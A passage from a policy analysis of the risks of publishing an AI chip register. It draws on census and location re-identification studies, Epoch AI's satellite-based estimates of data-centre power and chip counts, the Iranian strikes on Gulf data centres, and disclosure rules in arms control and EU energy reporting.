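These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a suburb with many runners, a randomly chosen house may also be within 100 metres of somebody's starting point, and the researchers do not report what proportion of houses are. A match also does not mean that a snooper could pick out the right house, because a town might have dozens of candidates. The researchers counted 262 of 638 towns and cities as feasible for somebody willing to visit 20 places. The three small cases they examined first are better evidence, because in those a single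 very active user lived in a town with one obvious starting point.

According to NC State, Strava told the researchers that it shows activity only where several users are active. The researchers replied that they had still found some users' homes and confirmed them using voter records. Both statements could be true if Strava counts users over an area larger than one driveway. The homes in small towns stood out for the same reason as the bases.

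### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The census experiment resembles a chip register more than the location studies do, because it concerns published tables about things that mostly stay in one place. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count of 308.7 million people. Many described a single census block, which may be a city block or an area with one resident. The Bureau swapped some households' records between places to protect their privacy, but otherwise relied on the fact that the tables had no rows for individuals.

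In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), many of them current or former Census Bureau staff, tried to reconstruct individual records from the census tables. The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Together, these tables give his full record.

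Larger blocks require a computer, which treats each published number as an equation and looks for a list of people that satisfies all of them. The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list fitted, so an outsider could know that it was exactly right without seeing any confidential data. Over the whole country, at most about 20% of rebuilt records could differ from the true ones, with ages counted in groups. Dinur and Nissim predicted this kind of reconstruction in 2003.

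Small blocks were easier to solve. The fully solved blocks averaged 22 residents, while the rest averaged about 114. More tables also helped. With 32 sets of tables, the researchers could be certain about 82.9 million people. Two more sets, both about race, added 14.3 million, although neither set named anyone or looked dangerous on its own.

The rebuilt records contained block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, but no names. To add names, the researchers matched the records by block, sex and age to other lists of people. The commercial lists were poor, and only 37% of their usable entries agreed with the census. The researchers therefore also tested how well an attacker with perfect information on names, addresses, sex and age could infer race and ethnicity.

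Most people on a block often have the same race and ethnicity, so guessing the most common answer can often be right without any reconstruction. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people for whom that guess is always wrong because their race and ethnicity differed from their block's most common answer. These people were also the only ones on their block of their sex and age group. The fully solved blocks had 3.4 million such people, and the rebuilt records gave the right race and ethnicity for 95% of them.

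### The dispute over the census results

The Bureau had earlier made a stronger claim, that an attacker with accurate outside data could correctly re-identify as many as 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that many different reconstructions fit the same tables. The tables for blocks mostly give age ranges, and exact ages appear only in the tables for larger areas called tracts. In one Wyoming tract, 13 black, non-Hispanic men were between 25 and 29, and their exact ages could be assigned to their blocks in 308,880 ways consistent with the tables.

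He made ten reconstructions for all 338 men of that age group in the tract and matched each to an invented list of names, since he could not use the real one. He could attach names to between 76% and 81% of the records in each reconstruction, but any two reconstructions had the same name for the same record only 16% of the time, on average. An attacker who had made just one reconstruction would have seen the high match rate but not the disagreement.

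Muralidhar was right that a high matching rate proves little, and that exact ages in a single reconstruction may be wrong. His test does not undermine the later result for 97 million people, because that result uses age groups and proves that only one list fits the tables. He argued that rebuilding records with grouped ages is easy, since it only means writing out the tables as a list. People still disagree about whether such a list does much harm. Other critics have argued that the method is no better than guessing. This may be true for people who resemble their neighbours, but it does not fit the figures for the 3.4 million who don't. Only the Bureau could check those figures against the confidential answers, and it was also defending the new system it had adopted for 2020.

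### Inferring what computers are doing

Records of a chip's use resemble people's traces more than records of its location do, because they change over time. In 2022, researchers at MIT released labelled logs of processor, GPU and memory use from the university's Supercloud cluster and invited others to work out which kind of neural network each job was running. They wanted computing centres to match machines to jobs more efficiently. The first methods the researchers tried classified most jobs correctly.

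This shows that someone with detailed logs and labelled examples can use telemetry to identify a type of workload. It is weaker evidence that a rival with neither could do the same. The logs came from inside the machines and covered one job at a time, while a usage record in a government file might contain one power reading per site per month. A university's jobs are also far smaller than the training runs that interest a foreign intelligence service, and a secret project would not supply labelled examples.

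The length of time over which power use is averaged determines which patterns remain visible. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so power use can rise and fall every few seconds. When a company rents out chips to answer users' questions, demand tends to vary with the time of day. Readings every second could show both patterns, but hourly readings could show only the daily one. Monthly averages hide both but can still show that a large run began in March and ended in May. They would provide little information about the model's size or design, because a small model trained for longer can use as much electricity as a large one.

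Combining sites would hide some of this, as it does for households. Pyrgelis and colleagues cite work by Buscher and colleagues on how many homes' electricity readings must be combined to hide one home's pattern. The number for data centres would probably be higher, since a single site can use a large share of a province's AI-related electricity.

Suppose nine data centres in a province use 400 megawatts between them, and their combined monthly average normally varies by up to 10 megawatts. On 1 March, one of them starts a ten-week training run that adds 35 megawatts. The monthly figures show an extra 35 megawatts in March and April, which is easy to see, but the extra 10 or so in May could be normal variation. Quarterly figures show an extra 12 megawatts in the first quarter and 15 in the second, only just above the normal variation. If the province instead had 60 sites whose total varied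 by 50 megawatts, nobody could detect the run from even the monthly figures without other information.

### From people to chips

Four location points single out a person because people move between places in distinctive combinations. Installed chips mostly stay where they are, so this danger is smaller for a chip register than the location experiments suggest. Twelve monthly entries for one hall give the same address twelve times, and rebuilding a chip's path from monthly counts would be easy but uninformative. But a smuggled batch in transit through two distributors and a warehouse in a third country leaves a trail that few other batches share, and three or four shipping dates might be enough to pick it out.

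An installed cluster can also be unique because of its size. If a company announces that it has bought 24,576 chips of a certain model, anyone can look for a row with that quantity in a register without names. That one public fact would identify the cluster, much as four points on a map can identify a record in location data. Rounding the quantities would help hide medium-sized clusters, but not the largest one in the country.

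Chip owners also have far fewer others to hide among. A thousand commuters gave some protection in the 2017 experiment and little in the 2024 one, while a country may have only nine companies with large AI data centres. A single company can also account for much of a total, whereas a commuter adds at most one to a station's hourly count. Census blocks with an average of 22 residents were small enough to solve exactly, and a register of 300 data centres across 100 districts would average three sites per district.

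Regular publication might increase the risk, because a monthly bulletin covers nearly the same operators each time. The software recognised groups of commuters with similarly stable membership, even at 9,500 people. The comparison is imperfect, because the software had been trained on 150 overlapping groups labelled by whether they included the target, whereas a national bulletin covers only one group. A rival could get closer to those conditions if the government also published totals by province, type of owner and model of chip.

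The information worth protecting may also differ. People usually know whether a large cloud company is included in the national total, so detecting its presence would be useless. Detection would matter more if the total covered only sites doing classified work. A rival interested in only one site would learn little from an average success rate of 54% or 91%. Knowing how that site differs from its neighbours would be more useful.

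## What outsiders have reconstructed about AI data centres

Researchers have already put together a mosaic of AI chips from public sources. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, runs the Frontier Data Centers Hub, an online database of the largest AI data centres. The database gives estimates of each site's power, computing capacity and cost, along with dated satellite images of its growth. This work covers the same buildings and chips that a register would list, whereas the experiments on phones and census tables were about people. It also shows what a rival could learn without stealing anything, which helps in judging how much a leaked register would add.

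### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or someone else's database, and the sites it has already identified help it recognise others. It learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and read elsewhere that some of them were in Madison County. The researchers looked through satellite images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites there.

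From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Many factories have one of these features, but few have all three.

Permits give some details that the images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Some applications also include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Local governments put many of these documents online so that residents can see what a company intends to build. Generator capacity is only a rough guide to a site's power, because some of the largest AI data centres now have much less backup than they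 would need to run at full load.

### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and diameter of the fans, together with the size of the unit, predict its cooling capacity fairly well. The researchers count the units in an image and calculate

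IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

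A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling estimate. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the building's seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The next step is to turn power into chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

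The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. Finally, the researchers multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed and express the result in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance.

Outside estimates are weakest on the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. Unless a company has announced the type, Epoch AI assumes that a building contains whatever chips its owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. Based on Epoch AI's overheads and Nvidia's specifications, 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 69,000 H100s, or about 48,000 of the newer GB200 chips, which together would match the performance of 121,000 H100s. A rival who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could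 be wrong about computing capacity by more than 40%.

### One site from start to finish

Epoch AI already had a record, in an older database, of the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Free, low-resolution satellite images showed roughly when builders cleared the land and finished each roof. Sharper commercial images showed substations, gas turbines and rows of cooling units with 24 fans each, which the researchers identified as air-cooled chillers. Crusoe, a company involved in the project, had published figures for power and chips in its 2024 impact report.

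The researchers had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy. With a PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 megawatts for computing equipment in each building.

Epoch AI now puts the whole site's IT power at 824 megawatts, equivalent to about eight such buildings, and its computing capacity at 1,019,000 H100 equivalents. If all the chips are GB200s, each uses about 1,200 watts. Multiplying by 1.74, Epoch AI's combined overhead for these servers, gives 2,088 watts per chip, so the site has room for about 395,000 chips. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, which makes roughly a million H100 equivalents, within about 2% of the published figure. Anyone can repeat this calculation by counting fans and reading a data sheet.

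The uncertainty is larger than that agreement suggests. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For a site like Abilene, that would mean a range of 590 to 1,150 megawatts, although having six sources should narrow it. Based on product specifications alone, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two. Its results were between 77% and 118% of reference values, but the researchers had used those same values to adjust the model, so the errors at new sites may be larger.

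Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They knew this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and an adversary probably would have too.

Permits and construction schedules also allow forecasts, which have been less reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of total power in July 2026 and Prometheus in May 2026. Abilene's current IT power implies a total of about 1.15 gigawatts. Prometheus is not among the five largest sites on the latest list, so it has at most 473 megawatts of IT power and is probably well below a gigawatt in total.

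### What satellite images can check

Satellite images can correct misleading company announcements. A trained analyst used them to follow the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, for the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The announcement was wrong unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures". An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, showed fenced construction yards on the site, though nothing in it identified a data centre.

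The same analyst studied Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had labelled two substations on a satellite image, one with 8 megawatts and the other with a planned 150. The analyst estimated another 150 megawatts from a third substation about the same size as the larger one. The utility put the total at 300, which supports the method, but this was not a blind test because the utility had announced that figure before the date of the image. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts.

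In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. FAS agrees that images cannot show chips, but values them for following construction and checking companies' claims. Construction photographs can show where the rows of server racks will go before the roof covers them, but once a building is finished, there may be little to see except cars in the parking lot. FAS's analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's hub, so FAS's assessment of the method is not entirely independent.

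FAS also doubts that analysts can find data centres from images alone. They need to know roughly where to look, and recent high-resolution images can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. A state with its own satellites would not have to buy images, but it would still have to choose where to point the satellites, and a list of addresses would solve that problem.

Thermal imaging may eventually reveal more about activity at data centres. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can photograph heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and FAS suggests future research on using it to observe data centres.

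### How much the public maps cover

Epoch AI's hub covers roughly three times as large a share of the world's AI computing capacity as it did a year ago. It opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100 equivalents, or about 15% by Epoch AI's own estimate. It now covers 96 sites in several countries, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that these sites had 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The five largest sites have about a quarter of the hub's total power, so a small number of records can cover a large share of the world's capacity.

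In an earlier project that relied mainly on documents, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 systems that had started operating since 2019. They ran automated web searches, used a language model to extract the names of possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages, and looked up the details by hand. From the combined records they calculated that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, and that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China 15%. No single announcement contains these figures, which are the kind of information a rival would compile records to get.

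Their dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and coverage varied widely by company. It included 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs (the AI chips Google designs for itself) and none of Apple's chips. Companies that sell computing power have reasons to advertise it, while Google used its chips internally and had less to gain from publicity. Pilz and colleagues still thought the distribution was broadly representative, but for total capacity by country they could check this only for China, for which a market research firm had published an estimate. The national shares are therefore less certain than the growth rate of the largest systems, which companies are more likely to announce.

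Ownership abroad is harder to establish. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched 193 countries for data centre projects to find out how much foreign computing power American law could reach through American operators. They found 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, some of them only planned. They recorded more than 20 facts about each where they could, such as its cost, purpose and operator's nationality. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% of the total by value.

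The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value. The American share by value could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 84%, even if everything they recorded was correct. They also had to estimate computing capacity from cost, because most projects did not disclose how many chips they had. Data collection ended in 2024, and some governments deliberately underreport their projects. An official register with operators' names could replace this range with a single figure, from which a rival could learn how much computing power Washington could cut off or inspect.

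### Why Epoch AI blurs its Chinese data

Epoch AI publishes the database that grew out of the work by Pilz and colleagues, but with less detail about China than about other countries. According to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numerical values to one significant figure. It may share the full data with researchers it trusts.

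Its stated reason is to protect its public sources and reduce the risk that owners will remove information. Reports had suggested that attention from American think tanks was making Chinese organisations less open. Pilz and colleagues add that some Chinese websites cited in public reports had since removed material or replaced it with malware. They also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems. In 2022, China had already stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, after announcements of new machines had often led to American sanctions.

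Epoch AI limits the detail it publishes to keep its sources available, not to keep targets secret. Its decision is not evidence that exact figures would help an attacker, and it publishes exact estimates and satellite images for American sites. But it does show an organisation deciding how much detail to publish based on how it expected other people to react. A government that published a chip register might similarly find that foreign owners stopped volunteering information or gave false answers.

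The list of fields that Epoch AI publishes gives an idea of how the blurring works:

| Field | Filled in, out of 482 records |
|---|---|
| Country | 466 |
| Number of main AI chips | 428 |
| Location | 406 |
| Link to a source | 286 |
| Owner | 284 |
| Users | 284 |
| Type of main AI chip | 283 |
| Power capacity as reported by the owner or press | 80 |

Four of the fields have between 283 and 286 entries each. If the missing data were simply unknown, these counts would likely vary more. Epoch AI probably removed all four fields from the same 200 or so records, most of them presumably Chinese. At least 120 of the records without a link still list a location, though it may be no more precise than a province.

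Rounding to the nearest 10,000 chips hides the size of small clusters more than large ones. A published figure of 20,000 chips means anything from 15,000 to 25,000, so the true count could differ from it by up to 25%. For a figure of 90,000, the same margin of 5,000 chips is only about 6%.

A second rounded figure can also weaken the protection. Suppose a reader knows that a cluster uses H100s, each of which accounts for about 1,430 watts under Epoch AI's formula for this database. If the row lists 20,000 chips and 30 megawatts, the actual power must be between 25 and 35 megawatts, so the cluster must have between about 17,500 and 24,500 chips.

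Epoch AI's method protects individual sources and owners, but the rounding has much less effect on totals because errors in different rows partly cancel. A reader can still estimate China's share of the dataset and its growth over time.

A determined rival could also repeat the searches, since the original sources were public. Quist would have considered the blurring futile for that reason. Epoch AI evidently sees some value in making people repeat the work, at least while the web pages are still online.

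### What a complete register would add

A rival using only the public maps already has the addresses of most of the largest American sites and a fair idea of their power. But the maps are far from complete. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that its map is missing roughly half of the world's capacity, and it doesn't know where that half is.

Much of the missing capacity may be in small sites. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power, and FAS notes that some are inside existing commercial buildings with no distinctive equipment. Even large sites can be hard to measure. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. A complete register would list all these sites, and a rival could rule out any building that wasn't on it.

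A record of AI chips and their use would also name the tenants of a data centre if its designers included that field. Epoch AI can often identify the owner of a large site but not who uses it, because AI companies rent capacity under contracts that are frequently secret. If a building has three tenants, photographs don't show how they divide it. To a rival interested in one developer or government agency, the tenant's name could be worth more than an exact count of chips.

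A count of chips by model would remove the need to guess their generation. It would correct errors at individual sites and show whether a country's older buildings had received new chips. Such an upgrade may not change the outside of a building, and Epoch AI's method can miss it because it infers the chips from the date the building began operating.

Even a complete register would not show how heavily the chips were used. Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity. For Abilene, that would be about 490–660 megawatts of IT power, but this range comes from a general rule, not a measurement of the site. Only usage records could show whether the chips were busy in a particular month, and identifying the workload would require the more detailed telemetry that researchers used at MIT.

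All of this assumes that a rival knows no more than the public does. An intelligence service may also have better satellites, intercepted messages and employees willing to talk, so it knows at least as much as the public maps show. A register would therefore probably reveal less new information to a rival than the difference between the register and Epoch AI's hub, but outsiders cannot measure how much less.

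### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged one in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon's Emirati cloud region has three groups of data centres, designed so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the groups and disrupted banks, payment firms and a ride-sharing service. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

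No known account explains how Iran found the buildings, and nothing published so far shows that it used a public map. Epoch AI's hub covered only American sites when it opened four months earlier. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, and publicly identifies only the regions where it groups them. But Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such facilities are hard to hide. Commercial directories also compile data centre locations from permits and news reports. Iran could have used a directory, its own agents, satellite images or all of them.

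A month later, on 3 April, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening a different site, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The video opened with a blurred satellite view and then switched to sharp night-vision footage, according to The Next Web (2026). The caption, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, was "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The video suggests that blurring a famous site on a popular map gives little protection, but it is propaganda and does not reveal where the Guards got the location or the footage.

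Iran's stated reason for attacking the Bahrain site is more relevant to a chip register. The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted it because Amazon hosted US military work there. Amazon declined to comment, and an American contractor told reporters that the more sensitive government work stays in facilities in the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected. If the Guards meant what they said, they chose the building for its tenant, and tenants are what outsiders find hardest to identify. An accurate list of tenants could have confirmed the Guards' belief, led them to a different building or shown that the military was not there.

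The threat continued after the first strikes. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)), but their claim is not independent confirmation. Amazon's damaged sites in both countries were still offline in September (Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026)). In December, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council told CNN that Iran had a list of American economic targets in the region (TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026)).

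Six people told Reuters that the UAE government was revising its plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi. Smaller sites would be harder to recognise from space than a campus that size, so a list of their addresses would be much more useful to an attacker.

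## Where other reporting regimes separate public totals from secret detail

A government with a chip register would have to decide which parts to publish, which to share with other governments and which to keep to itself. Negotiators and officials have already made such decisions about data on nuclear missiles, nuclear material and data centres' electricity use.

| Regime | What participants report | Who sees the detail | What the public sees |
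|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Missiles at each base, with identifiers for some | The other country | Three totals per country |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material, batch by batch, and designs of facilities | Agency staff who need it | Totals for groups of countries |
| EU data-centre database | Power, energy, water and equipment at each site | The European Commission, and each member state for its own territory | Totals and averages per country |

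### Missiles

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Twice a year, the two countries exchanged data that included the number of intercontinental missiles at each base and the identifiers of missiles and launchers not in service, but the public saw only totals. For September 2020, the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2020) lists 675 deployed missiles and bombers with 1,457 warheads for the United States, and 510 with 1,447 warheads for Russia. A third total for each country counts launchers and bombers, both deployed and not deployed.

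The two countries negotiated this line. The United States made Russian data available under the earlier START treaty but accepted Russia's demand to stop, according to Kristensen, who follows nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists. Each country could still publish more about its own forces. The United States released a fuller version of its data, so readers could look up details about American forces that Russia kept confidential about its own.

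Analysts soon began subtracting the totals from one another. FAS's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* subtracted Russia's 521 deployed missiles and bombers from its overall total of 865 and concluded that the other 344 were mainly retired missiles. Readers could also compare totals from different dates. The two countries' September 2020 figures add up to 1,185 deployed missiles and bombers with 2,904 warheads, while FAS's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) gives 1,168 with 2,813 warheads for the following March. The two countries had therefore removed a net 17 missiles and bombers and 91 warheads from deployment in six months, though the totals do not show which bases they came from.

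The United States separated totals from detail even more sharply in 2023. In March, after Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty, the United States stopped sending it detailed data. In May, it voluntarily published its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, according to The Moscow Times (2023). The State Department argued that openness between nuclear powers reduces misperception and costly arms competition.

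That argument is weaker for chips. A country often wants its rivals to know roughly how many warheads it has, because the number deters them. Knowing the number also does little to help an attacker, who would still have to find the country's missile submarines. But a rival that learns a country's total number of AI chips might see how far behind it is and buy more. Whether that harms the country depends on whether it would rather have rivals fear its capacity or underestimate it.

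### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its model safeguards agreement of 1972 requires a country to report the quantity and composition of each batch of material, and any later changes. These inventory lists are probably the closest thing in arms control to a chip register.

The agreement forbids the agency to publish or pass on what it learns, with narrow exceptions. The agency may share the information with staff who need it, and may give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors. It may publish summarised information about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree. The agency's annual reports accordingly give totals for groups of countries with the same type of agreement.

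The locations of nuclear sites are often public. The IAEA runs an open database that lists the names and capacities of the world's nuclear power reactors. It mostly protects information about the inside of a facility, such as its layout and exact stocks. A chip register could follow the same division for very large data centres that are already on public maps, but not for chips in an ordinary office building, because publishing the address would reveal that the chips are there.

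Under the agreement, the agency must also be prepared to examine especially sensitive drawings on a country's premises if the country asks, and the country need not hand over a copy. Inspectors could read a chip register in the same way, at a ministry in the country that owns the chips. Anyone who broke into the inspectors' computers would then find their notes but not the register.

Public figures can be much too coarse for inspectors but still useful to everyone else. Under guidelines agreed in 1997, nine countries pledged to publish their civilian plutonium holdings every year, rounded to the nearest 100 kilograms. Rounding can hide up to 50 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A country could therefore lose six bombs' worth of plutonium without its published figure changing, but the figure still shows whether the country holds 5 tonnes or 50.

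The agency shares its restricted reports on Iran, which give quantities of enriched uranium, with a board of 35 governments, and journalists usually obtain them within hours. These reports contain far less than the underlying accounts, but a chip register that many governments could read would have the same problem with leaks.

### Electricity at data centres

The EU already has site-level records of data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to submit an annual report giving the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, opening date, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. Operators do not have to report the number or model of AI chips.

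Even so, two of the fields can be combined to show how heavily a site used its equipment. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of installed computing equipment, which could use at most 876 gigawatt-hours in a year. If the operator reports 613 gigawatt-hours, the equipment ran at about 70% of its rated power on average. Outsiders currently have to assume that percentage from a general rule. An annual average would still not show when a training run began or ended.

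A member state can see only the records from its own territory, so a leak from its government would expose only that country's sites. A leak from the Commission, which can see every record, could expose the sites in all member states.

For each country, the public sees the number of reporting sites, how many fall into each size category, and their total installed power, energy use and water use. The public also sees average efficiency by type and size of data centre, but only for categories with at least three sites. This minimum does not apply to the totals.

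In a small country, the totals could reveal a single site. Suppose four data centres report, and their combined installed power is 83 megawatts. The size table shows three small ones, each between 0.5 and 1 megawatt, and one above 10. The small ones have between 1.5 and 3 megawatts together, so the large one must have between 80 and 81.5. The EU withholds the large one's name and municipality, but a reader could probably identify it if it is the country's only data centre of that size.

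Gaps in the database give some accidental protection. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that only about 770 sites, or 36% of those eligible, had reported, and that the Commission considered 80% of the data reliable. A Commission official said in September that about half now report, according to Forbes BiH's *EU kreće u ograničavanje potrošnje energije i vode u data centrima*. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's total for 2025 was 20.7 terawatt-hours. This is less than a third of the International Energy Agency's estimate of 68 terawatt-hours for 2024. If a rival stole the database, a building missing from it could still be a data centre, and apparent growth from one year to the next might only mean that more operators had reported.

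### The dispute over site-level secrecy

The EU regulation makes all site-level data confidential because disclosure would affect operators' commercial interests. It does not mention attackers or foreign intelligence.

Schmidt and Joyner traced the confidentiality clause to industry. The Commission's draft of December 2023 provided for publication "in aggregated form". Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then each proposed the same extra wording, which would make every individual record confidential, and the Commission added it almost word for word. An official replied that the Commission had received many comments and reflected them as usual, and the Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The draft already limited publication to totals, but the addition was also meant to stop people from getting individual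 records through freedom of information requests.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break EU transparency rules. They were especially concerned about the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case which data deserve commercial protection. People close to the Commission defended the clause on practical grounds, saying operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Epoch AI blurs its Chinese records partly for a similar reason.

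The evidence for this defence is mixed. A promise of secrecy was not enough to make most operators report. But most data centres refuse to tell the public how much electricity and water they use, according to *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (Hale, 2026). Nobody has tested whether fewer operators would report to the EU if it published everything.

In September 2026, the Commission adopted a compromise, subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. Each reporting site would receive a public label by August 2027 grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) says that other site-level data would stay confidential. The label would not give a site's total electricity use, and sites that serve only defence and civil protection need not report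 the data, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, filed a complaint with the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee later that month. The newsroom's *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that efficiency ratios hide how much electricity and water each site uses. The committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible.

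A data centre's PUE, the ratio of its total energy use to its computing energy use, doesn't reveal its size, since a 2-megawatt site and a 200-megawatt site can have the same PUE. But it can sharpen an estimate made from other sources. Suppose a permit shows that a site can draw 100 megawatts. An analyst who assumes a PUE of 1.4 would estimate that about 71 megawatts are available for computing. If the label gives a PUE of 1.15, the estimate rises to about 87 megawatts, enough for about a fifth more chips. The label covers a whole year, so the PUE at peak load could be somewhat different.

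Journalists have meanwhile made their own estimates. In December, *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) described a database of about 2,900 active and planned sites in 32 countries. Investigate Europe and its partners spent a year compiling it from commercial sources, operators' statements, national databases, planning documents and satellite images. A foreign state could do the same, but a leak of the EU's records would save it that effort and replace many of the estimates with reported figures.

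### Asking whether a dataset helps an attacker

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, US agencies removed maps and other geographic data from their websites because attackers might use them. In *Mapping the Risks*, a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) examined whether such data were dangerous. They surveyed 465 programmes, offices and initiatives at 30 federal agencies and departments, and identified 629 datasets that might describe critical sites. They asked whether each would help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack, and whether the same information was available elsewhere.

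Fewer than 6% of the datasets, or at most 37, seemed potentially useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or at most six, seemed both useful and unavailable elsewhere, and the researchers considered none of them critical. Many of the more than 300 sources they sampled outside the federal government offered similar information, and an attacker could often learn more by visiting the site.

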